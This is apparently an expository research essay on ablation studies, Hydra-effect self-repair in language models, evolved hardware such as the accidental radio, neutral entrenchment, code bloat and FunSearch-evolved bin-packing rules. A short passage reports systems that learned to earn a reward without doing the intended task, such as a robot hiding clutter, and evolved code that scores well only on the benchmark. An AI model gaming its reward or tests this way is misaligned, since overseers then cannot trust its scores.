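Zavaglia and colleagues applied this method to 148 people who had recently had strokes, dividing each side of the brain into eight regions. They needed scores for all 256 combinations of damaged and intact regions on each side, but had only 77 patterns of damage on the left and 72 on the right. They trained a program on the real patients and used it to predict the missing scores. This is a sensible solution, but most of the scores are therefore estimates, and a different prediction program could change the result.

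### What goes in the part's place

Removing a part always leaves something in its place, even if only a gap. Thompson could fix a cell's output at 0 or at 1, and Jonas and Kording fixed each transistor at "on". If they had used "off" instead, they would almost certainly have found a different set of necessary transistors.

A part of a neural network can be removed in more ways, because its output is a number or a list of numbers. Researchers commonly replace that output with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on some other input. The choice can greatly change the result. For example, language models have massive activations, which are values that stay huge and nearly constant whatever the text. Setting them to zero ruins the model's performance, while setting them to their average does almost no harm.

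Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all of these replacements on one scale. They gave language models pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted, one true and one false, and asked for a verdict on each. Take a neuron, one of the small computing units in a network, that has different values on the two statements. The dose of a replacement value *v* is

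*λ* = 2(*m* − *v*)/*Δ*

where *m* is the midpoint between the neuron's two normal values, and *Δ* is its value on the other statement minus its value on this one. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was. At 0 it carries no information about which statement the model is reading, and at −1 it has the value that belongs to the opposite statement.

Suppose the neuron's value is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Replacing it with the average, 2, gives a dose of 0 for both, which is what most people would mean by removing the neuron's information. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement and +2 on the false one. The neuron then signals "false" on the true statement, more strongly than it normally does on the false one, and doubles its normal signal on the false statement. A researcher who zeroed this neuron might find that the model got worse at recognising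 true statements and better at recognising false ones, and could build a theory to explain a difference that came from the choice of zero.

Averages are safer, but the average over a whole data set may still differ slightly from the midpoint of a particular pair. Because the formula divides by *Δ*, that small error becomes a large dose when the neuron's two values are close together. Ahmad and colleagues point out that in all three standard methods the dose depends on the data and isn't chosen by the experimenter.

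Test conditions also matter. If the imaginary radio were plugged into the mains, even removing both batteries would have no effect. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how two language models come to handle words with several meanings, whether an attention head counted as necessary depended on which layers were examined and when in training. Attention heads are units that carry information from one word of a text to another. In the larger model, ablating the chosen heads did most damage to what could be read from the first twelve layers. In the final layers, the damage was no different from that caused by ablating other heads, except at one stage of training. In the smaller model, one head mattered early in training and its neighbour mattered later.

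Removing a part can also seem harmless because the test is too coarse to detect the effect, as happened with some of Thompson's cells. Jonas and Kording would have counted the removal of a transistor as harmless even if it garbled the picture from the second frame onwards. Overall scores can also miss changes that cancel out. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which compressing a language model hardly changed its accuracy, although some right answers became wrong and some wrong answers became right.

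### When other parts make up for the loss

Each battery in the imaginary radio works the same way whether or not the other is there. In real systems, the remaining parts may change what they do after an ablation, as Gregory warned, and sometimes the change hides the damage.

Language models are a good place to study the effects of removing a part. Each layer adds its output to a running total, which the model finally converts into a score, called a logit, for every possible next word. Researchers can therefore calculate how much each layer contributes directly to the score of the favoured word. Removing a layer should lower that score by at least the layer's direct contribution, and perhaps by more, since later layers may also have been using its output.

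In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that removing a layer from a language model usually lowered the score of the model's favoured next word by less than the layer had contributed to it. They gave a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) 1,209 unfinished statements of fact, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They then ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on a different statement. In their examples, after they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer added more to the score than before. Some late layers of another type, which normally lower the score, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was near the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

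Two toy formulas in the same paper illustrate the problem for ablation. In both, part *x* copies the input *u*, and the output is *x* + *y*, where *y* is the contribution of a second part. In the first system, *y* is always −*x*, so the output is 0 whether or not *x* is working. In the second, *y* is 0 while *x* works and *u* when *x* fails, so the output is always *u*. Removing *x* has no effect on the output of either system, even though *x* supplied the entire output of the second system until it was removed and never influenced the output of the first.

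Nobody had trained the model to compensate for missing parts. An earlier study of a smaller model, GPT-2 Small, had suggested that backup parts come from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts at random. But McGrath and colleagues saw the effect in a model trained without dropout. They conjectured that training sometimes breaks parts by accident, so a network with backups does better. They could measure the size of the compensation, but its origin remained unknown.

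Ahmad and colleagues think the parts that seem to step in after a removal were already active in the undamaged model, counteracting the part that was removed. On this account, the name "Hydra effect" is misleading because it suggests that something grows in response to the injury. The effect is like what happens when a motor drives a wheel against a brake that presses harder the faster the wheel turns. If the motor weakens, the brake eases off, so the wheel slows less than it would under constant braking, even though no backup motor has started.

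To tell the two pictures apart, they weakened a signal gradually instead of removing it. In each of four language models, they found one or two neurons that carried slightly more than half of the model's ability to tell true statements from false ones. They turned these neurons down in steps and measured the contribution, *E*, of other parts further along. A backup that switches on in an emergency should stay level at first and then rise. A brake should ease off steadily, following a straight line:

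*E*(*λ*) = *own* + *γλ*

Here *own* is what the part contributes at a dose of 0, and *γ* is the slope, which is negative for a brake, which the paper calls a "counterweight". Of the 81 parts that the weakened neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 passed the signal on. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses with a median error of about 9 per cent of each part's range. This is good evidence against a sudden switch, though Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that some other smooth curve might fit as well.

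Models in which two neurons shared the main signal also showed an interaction of the kind in the formula above. Slightly weakening both neurons changed the later parts by more than the sum of the changes from weakening each one alone. When only one was weak, the other still carried part of the signal. All the evidence from these four models comes from one task with a one-word answer, so it is too early to say that every case of apparent repair works this way.

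Gupta and colleagues studied a different task, completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". Some attention heads find that name and raise its score relative to "John", while others, the suppressors, lower it. Gupta and colleagues ablated the heads that find the name and kept a full account of what followed:

*H* = *D* − *R* − *B* − *N*

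*D* is the direct contribution that the ablation removed, and *H* is the harm left at the output. *R* is how much the suppression weakened, *B* is the extra contribution from all the other parts, and *N* is a correction for the model's final rescaling of its total. In the model GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. The suppressors accounted for 0.32 of this and the other parts for 0.51.

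So the known suppressors did only about a third of the repair. This doesn't refute the account in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, because some of the other parts could also have been unidentified counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in GPT-2 Small on the same type of sentence and found that seven, all of them counterweights, followed the straight line. To settle the question in GPT-2 XL, someone would have to weaken the heads gradually there too.

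More surprisingly, Gupta and colleagues found that the largest of six models recovered much less than the smallest from the same direct damage of 0.5 logits. All six were trained on the same data in the same order. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, recovered the whole loss and gained about 0.05 logits. In the largest, with 12 billion, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits remained lost. One reason is that the suppressors normally remove about 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest has much less suppression to release. The other parts also helped much less in the larger models.

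Someone who tested only the smallest model might conclude that the heads that find the name are unnecessary, or even slightly harmful. If they then compressed or deleted those heads in the largest model, most of the damage would reach the output.

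## Why does evolutionary search produce parts that nobody can explain?

Evolutionary search produces unexplained parts mainly because it keeps whatever raises the score, whether or not anyone understands how it works. In a physical circuit, even a stray effect of the wiring or the laboratory can help. In both hardware and pure software, a part that did nothing when it appeared can become necessary later, and a part may survive because it protects the designs that contain it from damage during the search, although the finished design gains nothing from it.

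### A radio nobody asked for

In *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, Layzell (1998) described the board he had been building to make evolved circuits easier to measure. Its roughly 1,500 electronic switches could join plug-in components in any combination.

In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe how they tried to evolve an oscillator on this board. An oscillator is a circuit whose output swings up and down at a steady rate, here 25,000 times a second (25 kHz). Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, which stores charge, and a resistor, which controls how fast the charge drains away. Large capacitors are difficult to make on a chip, so the aim was to do without them. The search could use ten transistors and the switches.

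Logic gates connected in a loop tend to oscillate anyway, but a network of transistors does so only under precise conditions, which a random circuit almost never meets. Preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation confirmed this. The final fitness function therefore also gave credit for any output at all, even noise:

fitness = *a* + *k* × (*L* / *H*) × (*T* − | *T* − *f* |)

*a* is the average strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency, *T* is the target frequency and *k* is a constant. *L* and *H* are the lowest and highest frequencies measured, so *L*/*H* rewards a steady frequency. Each test took twenty samples 100 microseconds apart, about two milliseconds in all. Below 60 Hz only *a* counted, so a circuit could not score for frequency by picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains.

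Ten of the twenty runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target, with an output of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The waves were steady enough over two milliseconds to earn a good score.

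To pick up such weak signals, a circuit needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The metal tracks printed on the board served as the aerial and led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. When someone brought a hand close to one of these circuits, its output voltage rose and stayed high, then fell if the person touched earth. This is good evidence that the input was very sensitive, but weaker evidence about where the signals came from, and Bird and Layzell report no trial with the computers switched off.

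An ordinary circuit diagram would not have revealed the radio, because it would have shown the transistors and closed switches but left out the open switch, which isn't supposed to carry a signal. Thompson's grey cells were hard to explain for a similar reason. A signal that arrived through the air counted as much toward the score as one that arrived through a wire.

The ten circuits that did oscillate are in some ways more puzzling. The search had brought their frequency within 1 per cent of the target, but it changed by as much as 30 per cent when the researchers replaced the transistors with others of the same type. The researchers also built a simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected in the real circuit, and the simulated circuits didn't oscillate at all. The simulation probably left out some effect of the switches. Each switch is a semiconductor device with a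 little capacitance and inductance, and a probe can reach only its two ends. It is therefore still unclear how the circuits keep time, even though their overall function is known.

### The laboratory as part of the circuit

Layzell had already seen a circuit make use of the measuring equipment, in an experiment to evolve a NOT gate. A NOT gate's output is high when its input is low, and low when its input is high. After about 2,500 generations, the search found a circuit that did this almost perfectly, though it had no connection to the 0-volt line for current to return through. The current was returning through the oscilloscope instead, which has a resistance of 10 million ohms, and the circuit stopped working when the oscilloscope was unplugged. Bird and Layzell add that the circuit worked in a simulation with a resistor in the oscilloscope's place, so the current's route and the role of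 the oscilloscope as a necessary part are both known.

An earlier NOT gate had a less dramatic oddity. Layzell started that search from a poor design that used one transistor, and over 470 generations its score rose from 32,000 to 97,000. The transistor and its basic arrangement stayed the same. The main change was that every spare path now led to the 0-volt line. Each closed switch has a resistance of roughly 50 ohms, so connecting several in parallel lowered the total resistance and gave the gate a wider swing between high and low. On the diagram, these extra connections look like useless duplicates.

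Some of the evolved oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite good power supplies and filters on the mains. The circuits didn't strictly need the iron, because when Bird and Layzell loaded the circuit onto the board again, it worked whether the iron was on or off. But it failed if they set the switches in a different order from the original one.

They suggest that the circuit depended on some starting condition, such as a charge left somewhere on the board, which only that sequence produced. Unplugging the iron would then have sent a tiny disturbance through the power supply and knocked the circuit out of a state it couldn't return to by itself. If so, the circuit needed that order of switching to oscillate, although removing components would not have revealed this. If the condition was a charge, its location remains unknown.

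In each of these cases, the circuits came to rely on something that stayed the same throughout the search, such as the order in which the program set the switches. Bird and Layzell compare the circuits to organisms that can specialise narrowly because their surroundings hardly vary.

Unexplained parts can also arise without an evolutionary algorithm. In 1958 Gordon Pask, a British pioneer of cybernetics, put small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current through them. Threads of iron grew where most current flowed and dissolved where it stopped. The user rewarded the behaviour they wanted with more current, which let the threads grow further. In about half a day, Pask trained one of these dishes to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone, although nobody had given it a microphone. Thread growth was sensitive to vibration, temperature and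 magnetic fields, and the reward favoured threads that used the vibration.

Bird and Layzell draw three conditions from Pask's dish and their own radio. The device must be in the physical world, its components must have no fixed functions, and they must respond to many kinds of influence. Thompson's unclocked gates meet all three.

Software also commonly achieves good scores in unforeseen ways. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts from across machine learning, many of them about systems that learned by trial and error to earn a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. A surprising solution needn't contain unexplained parts, though. If a cleaning robot gets a good score by hiding clutter in a cupboard, its owner can easily see how it did so.

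### How a dispensable part becomes necessary

Evolved software also contains parts that seem to have no reason to be there, and stray physical effects can't explain those. One source is entrenchment. Its purest form is constructive neutral evolution, which the biologist Arlin Stoltzfus described in 1999. In it, a system becomes more complicated and comes to need its extra parts without ever working better.

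An evolving program might have to report how far apart two numbers are. At first it subtracts the smaller from the larger and prints the answer.

1. A mutation inserts a new line after the subtraction: "if the answer is negative, drop the minus sign". The answer is never negative, so the line does nothing and the score stays the same.
2. A second mutation changes the subtraction to "first number minus second number". For 3 and 8 this gives −5, which would have been a fatal mistake in the original program. The new line turns −5 into 5, so the score still doesn't change.
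3. Someone now deletes the new line to see what it does. The program gives a wrong answer whenever the second number is the larger one.

The line is now necessary, but the program is no better than it was at the start. According to the review *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, Stoltzfus called the spare ability in step 1 "excess capacity". In 2010, Michael Gray and colleagues described the process as a ratchet and called the protective effect of this spare ability "pre-suppression", because the remedy is in place before the fault occurs.

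The toy program also shows why the ratchet seldom reverses. There are four ways to write the subtraction: larger minus smaller, smaller minus larger, first minus second, and second minus first. With the extra line in place, all four give the right answer. Without it, only larger minus smaller does. If mutations keep changing one form into another at random, the program will need the extra line three-quarters of the time. If the program makes five separate subtractions and sends all the results through the same line, that line is dispensable only when all five are written as larger minus smaller at once, which has a probability of (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024.

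Real mutations aren't so evenly balanced, but the argument requires only a bias toward creating dependencies. *The Constructive Neutral Evolution of Behaviour* argues in general terms that undoing a dependency usually requires one particular mutation to reverse, while many different mutations can create another. It adds that systems generally tolerate gaining a component better than losing one.

An engineer could easily describe the extra line's role, dropping minus signs, but would be baffled by why the program produces them. The arrangement can be explained only by its history, not by any benefit to the program. On the selected effect account, the line had no function while it was spreading. In a circuit with hundreds of interacting parts, it might be hard even to see that one part was correcting another.

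Biologists have proposed this explanation for several features of cells. In one example, a cell has machinery that can correct certain errors in its RNA, the working copies of its genes. Once the machinery exists, the corresponding errors in the genes do no harm and can accumulate until the cell can't live without the correction. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* describes the general result as an "accidental dependency", in which the organism has gained a working part but no fitness. Biologists usually have to reconstruct such histories, and it can be hard to rule out a past advantage that is no longer apparent.

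A stronger case involves a ring of proteins that fungi use to pump acid into a compartment of the cell. *Domestication of self-splicing introns during eukaryogenesis* cites experiments by Finnigan and colleagues on how that ring became more complex. A gene duplicated by accident, the two copies lost different abilities, and the ring then needed both.

These biological accounts rely on weak selection, because strong selection would remove useless material before anything came to depend on it. Selection in an evolutionary algorithm can be very strong overall but still weak between similar candidates. Only chance decides between candidates with equal scores, and noisy measurements make many slightly different candidates look equal. Several of Thompson's cells had effects too small for his tests to detect individually. A mutation that made such a cell slightly more or less important would often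 have gone undetected during evolution too.

To observe entrenchment as it develops, researchers have to ablate parts of a system's ancestors as well as parts of the system itself. Lenski and colleagues (2003) could do this in *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* because their organisms were computer programs, and the computer saved every ancestor. The programs copied themselves, with occasional mutations, and competed for processing time. They received extra time for performing logical operations on numbers. The most demanding operation, EQU, compares two strings of bits and marks the positions where they match.

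EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations, where the researchers rewarded EQU but none of the simpler operations, it never evolved. They then replaced each instruction in a program, one at a time, with an instruction that does nothing, and checked which operations the program could still perform. EQU needed many instructions working together. The first programs able to perform it differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but many much older mutations had also become crucial to it, including a few that were harmful when they first appeared.

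This is entrenchment, but mostly not the neutral kind, because many of the older instructions had spread by helping with simpler operations before EQU came to depend on them. The bones of the human middle ear have a similar history. Bird and Layzell recount that one of them descends from a bone that was part of the gill apparatus in fish and later propped up the jaw, before it carried sound. Someone who knew only the finished ear could work out what the bone does, but could not tell from that why it has its present form.

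The programs also differ from Thompson's circuit in having no stray capacitance. A computer executes their instructions exactly, so anyone with enough patience can trace each number through the program and find how an instruction affects the result. It is still difficult to describe the job of one instruction when dozens of others have to be in place for it to do anything.

### Code that does nothing

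Genetic programming is a form of evolutionary algorithm in which the candidates are computer programs, or instructions for building something such as a circuit. The American computer scientist John Koza did much to develop it. New candidates come largely from crossover, which cuts a piece out of one program and puts in a piece from another. The programs that result are often full of code with no effect on the output. For example, a search for a program that squares a number might produce this:

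*x* × *x* + (*x* − *x*) × (3*x* + 7 − *x*/2)

Since *x* − *x* is always zero, the last bracket makes no difference, however long it becomes. Biologists call the stretches of a gene that the cell cuts out before making a protein "introns", and programmers borrowed the word for code like this.

Deleting the last two brackets leaves the program's answers unchanged, so by the definition used here they aren't a necessary part. They could still have mattered to the search. In *Complexity Compression and Evolution* (1995), Peter Nordin and Wolfgang Banzhaf argued that such code protects a program's descendants from crossover, because a cut that lands in inert code does no damage. In a simplified version of their argument, the share of offspring that come through unharmed is

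1 − *d* × (*E* / *N*)

where *N* is the length of the program, *E* is the length of the part that has an effect, and *d* is the chance that a cut in that part ruins the program. Take two programs that give identical answers, each with 20 working instructions, and let *d* be 0.75. If the first program contains nothing else, only 25 per cent of its offspring survive intact. If the second carries 80 inert instructions as well, the figure is 85 per cent. The padded program leaves more than three times as many sound descendants, and its padding spreads with it.

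The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that protection is why programs fill up with inert code. W. B. Langdon and Riccardo Poli offered a simpler explanation in *Fitness Causes Bloat* (1997), one that doesn't require protection. Far more long programs than short ones achieve any given score. Once a search stops finding improvements, it wanders among programs with the same score, and most of those are long.

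Sean Luke went further in *Code Growth Is Not Caused by Introns* (2000). Luke prevented one important kind of inert code from spreading, which should have slowed growth if protection was driving it, but the programs grew even more. Luke concluded that inert code accumulates because programs grow, not the other way round. This is strong evidence against protection as the explanation of growth, though inert code could still shield a program once it is there. That shielding may not help the search, because a cut that changes nothing also can't improve anything.

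Another reason for doubt is that much of the inert material is present from the start, before selection for protection could have added it. Koza (2010), in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, observes that the best candidate in the first, random generation often has only a few parts that do anything.

It can be hard to tell whether a part helped the evolutionary search. The evolved NOT gate that used the oscilloscope had two transistors, one of which seemed to have no purpose. When Layzell unplugged it, the score didn't change. The fitness of the whole population had stayed close to that of its best member, which suggested that mutations were doing little harm. Layzell wondered whether the idle transistor contributed to this, but said it would take more analysis to find out.

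In a later experiment, the search could use up to ten transistors, more than a NOT gate normally needs. After 4,000 generations, the best circuit used eight, many of them only partly connected. Unplugging any one of the eight made the circuit fail, but there was no obvious reason for it to need so many, and it performed no better than the earlier gate.

Layzell then removed each transistor from the board in turn and tested all fifty circuits in the final population. The best circuit was fragile, but at least one circuit still scored more than 75 per cent of the maximum whichever transistor was missing. The same was true for almost every pair of transistors. He suggested that the population's tolerance of missing parts might be a major reason for the odd layout, since all fifty circuits were closely related.

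That is possible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. A population can tolerate damage because its members differ a little, even if that tolerance shaped none of them. Entrenchment would also produce eight necessary transistors where fewer would do. Layzell warned that his suggestions weren't conclusive. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to check the ancestors to find out when each transistor became necessary, and whether populations that could spare it had done better.

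### What a stricter search costs

These troubles may come from giving the search too much freedom. A simulation limits that freedom, because no signal can travel by a route that the programmer left out. Layzell describes an oscillator that Thompson evolved in a simulation of a hundred logic gates, each with a delay of about a nanosecond. It ran at 4 kHz, so each cycle lasted more than 100,000 times as long as the delay of a single gate. Analysis showed that two fast oscillations of almost the same frequency combined to produce a slow beat, as two slightly mistuned strings do. Bird and Layzell looked for the same mechanism in one of the physical oscillators and didn't find it.

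Simulation makes the route easier to trace, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand the result. *Evolving Inventions* (Koza, Keane and Streeter, 2003) describes a circuit that Koza's group evolved in a simulator, a cubic function generator, whose output follows the cube of its input. It was more accurate than a circuit that human engineers had recently patented for the same job, but also more complicated. At least one of its transistors contributed nothing. Nobody understood how the rest of the circuit worked, even though every law it obeyed was written into the simulator.

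Another way to restrict a search is to give it some of an engineer's knowledge. Koza, Jones and colleagues explain in *Toward Automated Design of Industrial-Strength Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming* that they deliberately left this knowledge out of their earlier searches to show what the method could achieve unaided. In a newer project to design a commercial type of amplifier, they eliminated circuits that drew absurd amounts of current or lacked a connection to the input, the output or the power supply. They limited resistors and capacitors to a practical range of values. They also let the search insert small groups of transistors that engineers already knew to be useful, such as a current mirror, which copies a current from one branch of a circuit to another.

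Restrictions like these can let a search find simpler circuits with less computation. *Toward Industrial-Strength Automated Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming* (Koza, Jones and colleagues, 2004) reproduces some results from Thanwa Sripramong's doctoral thesis on evolved amplifiers. A run without a library of known subcircuits took at least 199 generations, examined about two million candidates, and ended with a circuit of complexity 42. Three runs with the library took 15 to 18 generations and fewer than 100,000 candidates each, and produced circuits with complexities of 10, 14 and 17. The gap is large, but this isn't a careful comparison, because there was only one run without the library and it used a different population size.

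One drawback of building circuits from a library of subcircuits is that someone has to know in advance which ones are useful. This is not very hard for a familiar device such as an amplifier. But for a task that nobody has solved before, there may be no library, or the library may steer the search towards solutions people already have.

Evolving a reliable circuit takes more computing time. If it has to work in the cold, in the heat and on a weak battery, the search must test every candidate under those conditions. Koza and colleagues point out that each additional factor multiplies the computing time by two or three. Testing at three temperatures, three supply voltages and three grades of component would take 27 simulations instead of one. Their amplifier also had to satisfy sixteen separate measures of performance, which are hard to combine into one score. If a score gives equal weight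 to amplification, distortion and bias (an unwanted shift in the output voltage), a plain piece of wire scores very well, because it neither distorts the signal nor shifts it. Almost any change to the wire lowers the score, so the search gets stuck, as Thompson's early runs did.

A reliable design may also need more parts. Layzell's example is the BC109, a common transistor. Simulations usually assume that it amplifies current 350 times, but the actual figure ranges from 200 to 800. An engineer who knows the exact figure for one transistor can build an amplifier around it with two resistors, but the amplifier will fail with a different BC109. The standard design works with any BC109 whose amplification is above a minimum, and it uses about four times as many external components, each with a role that an engineer can look up.

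Bird and Layzell accept that constraints make circuits easier to understand, but they think too many would rule out the unusual designs that make evolutionary search worthwhile. A rule against using the stray properties of switches would have prevented the unwanted accidental radio, but it would probably also have prevented the ten oscillators that reached 25 kHz without a capacitor.

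## Do programs evolved by AI contain such parts?

Programs evolved with the help of a language model do contain such parts. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025), Herrmann and Pallez analyzed two short evolved rules for packing items into bins. One rule has ten lines that appear to serve a purpose but can be deleted without any effect. The other depends on a line whose purpose they could find only by experiment. Like the instructions in Lenski's self-copying programs, these lines are easy to trace, but their role is harder to find. Other studies describe parts whose role is clear but which are useless in practice, because they raise the score only on the benchmark, the fixed set of tests used in the search.

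### A language model in place of random mutation

FunSearch, which Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in December 2023, replaces the blind crossover of genetic programming with a language model that writes the new candidates. It works in a loop:

1. A person writes the outline of a program, leaving one crucial function open, and a fitness function that runs the program and scores it.
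2. FunSearch picks some high-scoring versions of the open function and puts them into a prompt.
3. The language model writes a new version.
4. FunSearch runs and scores the new version, stores it if it works, and returns to step 2.

A FunSearch run can take days and millions of requests to the model. AlphaEvolve, a later Google DeepMind system, follows the same pattern. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that AlphaEvolve's mutations follow the programming language's grammar and the parent programs' logic, and can incorporate advice from the user, rather than changing characters at random. The evolving program is often itself a search procedure with a fixed amount of time to find a good mathematical object. The score then depends on the best object found, so it carries even less information about any single line.

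Selection works as it did in Thompson's experiment, since only the total score counts, but the parts look more purposeful than flipped bits in a chip's configuration. A language model has learned from code that people wrote, so its lines come with sensible variable names, tidy lists of thresholds and explanatory comments, whether or not the lines do anything useful.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, recorded 121 runs of four such systems on sixteen tasks. The most common kind of edit only adjusted numerical constants. About 30 per cent of the lines added during the search were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. On the mathematical tasks, the best programs were typically 1.33 times as long as the starting program and contained 1.70 times as many numbers. In runs of a hundred iterations, the final program was typically descended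 from the starting program in only six steps on the mathematical tasks and four on the programming contests.

The ancestors are few and all saved, so it should be easy to find out when each line became necessary. The software that Pelleriti and colleagues built can return to any point in a run, remove a component and score the program again. But their four main analyses cover program size and ancestry, recurring lines, the repeatability of improvements, and the tuning of constants. None is a full count of necessary lines like the one Lenski's group made for its digital organisms.

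### Ten lines that can go

Bin packing is the problem of fitting items of various sizes into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before the next one appears. Three traditional rules choose among the bins already in use that have enough room. FirstFit picks the first, BestFit the fullest, and WorstFit the emptiest.

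FunSearch evolved a function that gives every bin a score, and the item goes into the bin with the highest score. Herrmann and Pallez call one of the results c12. It is for bins of capacity 150 and items whose sizes are whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely. The score depends only on how much space would be left after the item went in:

| Space left | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
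| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 18 | 0.98 |
| 19 or 20 | 0.98 |
| 21 | 0.98 |
| More than 21 | 0.99 |

The scores from 0.9 to 0.98 never affect which bin the program chooses, though they look like careful fine-tuning. An empty bin is always available, and it would score 0.99 because no item is larger than 100, which leaves at least 50 units free. Herrmann and Pallez point out that the ten lines of code covering 8 to 20 units can be removed. The test for 21 units or less would then catch all those bins and give them 0.98, which is still too low for them to be chosen.

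That last test has to stay. If it were also removed, a bin with 8 to 21 units left would score 0.99, the same as an empty bin, and the rule would start using such bins. The tests are redundant in the same way as the two batteries in the imaginary radio. Deleting any one of the five earlier tests has no effect, because the next test handles its cases, but the block as a whole is necessary.

The block's role is also clear. No item is smaller than 20 units, so a bin with less than 20 units left cannot take another. Leaving 7 or fewer units unused is acceptable, but leaving 15 unused is wasteful if many more items are coming, because a better match will probably turn up. In 1,000 tests with 500 items each, c12 used on average 2 per cent fewer bins than BestFit. With fewer than about 90 items it did worse than BestFit, which is consistent with the gain coming from waiting for better matches.

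The ten lines are a modern example of code that has no effect, which is common in genetic programming. They may have had an effect in an earlier version, or the language model may have written a long list of thresholds because programmers often do.

### The line that looks at the bin next door

The other rule, c14, is for bins of capacity 100 and items whose sizes cluster around 40. (The sizes follow a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve common in engineering.) It is only a few lines long. For an item of size *s* and a bin with *b* units of space, it first calculates

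*f*(*s*, *b*) = (*b* − *c*)² / *s* + *b*² / *s*² + *b*² / *s*³

where *c* is the space in the emptiest bin, which is 100 as long as there is an empty one. It then makes this number negative for every bin that the item would not fill exactly. Up to this point, the rule is easy to follow. The value of *f* is large for a nearly full bin and small for an empty one, so after the change of sign an empty bin has the highest score unless there is an exact fit. If the code stopped here, it would almost never put an item into a partly filled bin unless the item filled it completely, which would waste a great deal of space.

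The next line subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score. It appears as `score[1:] -= score[:-1]` in the full code in Sim, Renau and Hart's *Beyond the Hype* (2025). The bins are in no meaningful order, so it is hard to see why the contents of one bin should affect the score of the next.

Suppose an item of size 20 arrives when three bins are in use, with 60, 30 and 50 units of space:

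| Bin | Space | Score before the subtraction | Score after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | −89.5 | −89.5 |
| 2 | 30 | −247.4 | −157.9 |
| 3 | 50 | −131.6 | 115.8 |
| 4 | 100 (empty) | −26.3 | 105.3 |
| 5 | 100 (empty) | −26.3 | 0 |

The subtraction puts the item in bin 3 instead of a new bin, because bin 2, just before it, is nearly full and has a very low score. If bins 1 and 2 are swapped, the spaces become 30, 60 and 50. The bin with 60 units of space now follows the nearly full one and has the highest score, 157.9. The item therefore goes into a different bin, although only the order of the bins has changed.

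The line is necessary, and anyone can work through its arithmetic with a pocket calculator. But Herrmann and Pallez write that at this point they could no longer interpret the rule from its code alone. The formula suggested that c14 might behave somewhat like WorstFit, since it tends to favour emptier bins, so they ran it on 50,000 items and compared each decision with WorstFit's.

When neither rule opened a new bin, the two usually chose the same one. The main difference was that c14 often opened a new bin when WorstFit would have used an old one. In most of those cases, the item would have left less than about 20 units in the old bin. They concluded that c14 behaves roughly as follows:

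1. If the item fits some bin exactly, put it there.
2. Otherwise, if some bin in use would have more than about 20 units left, use the emptiest one.
3. Otherwise, open a new bin.

This is the same principle as in c12. Small items are rare, so the rule avoids leaving gaps that few later items could fill. But the number 20 does not appear in c14's code, and Herrmann and Pallez do not derive it from the formula.

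A second example suggests how such a threshold could arise. If the three bins in use have 35, 38 and 36 units of space, an item of 20 would leave a gap of less than 20 in any of them. Because the bins are about equally full, the subtraction nearly cancels the scores of the second and third, which end up at 18.5 and −12.2. The first empty bin has a small penalty, and subtracting the large negative score of the bin before it raises its score to about 182, so the item goes into a new bin. Determining whether this explains a threshold near 20 would take a proper analysis. The three-step description is also approximate, and Herrmann and Pallez found that c14 departs from it noticeably. The line's role is therefore known in outline, like that of Thompson's grey cells.

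The last term of the formula, *b*²/*s*³, may also do almost nothing. For an item of size 20, it adds at most 1.25 to scores that reach the hundreds, and it adds less for larger items.

### A simpler rule, and a dispute about the word "interpretable"

Herrmann and Pallez turned the principle into a rule with two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b* (not the *b* of the formula above). If the item would leave no more than about *a* units in some bin, it goes into the fullest such bin. Otherwise, the rule uses FirstFit, BestFit or WorstFit to choose among the bins that would have at least about *b* units left. If there are none, the item goes into a new bin.

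For the items that c12 was evolved for, the best version used FirstFit with *a* = 5 and *b* = 24, and it needed 0.71 per cent fewer bins than c12. For c14's items, the best version used WorstFit with *a* = 1 and *b* = 21. It beat BestFit by 3.39 per cent but c14 by only 0.12 per cent. Finding good values for *a* and *b* takes a few minutes on a laptop. Herrmann and Pallez concede that it may have helped them to know in advance that BestFit could be beaten.

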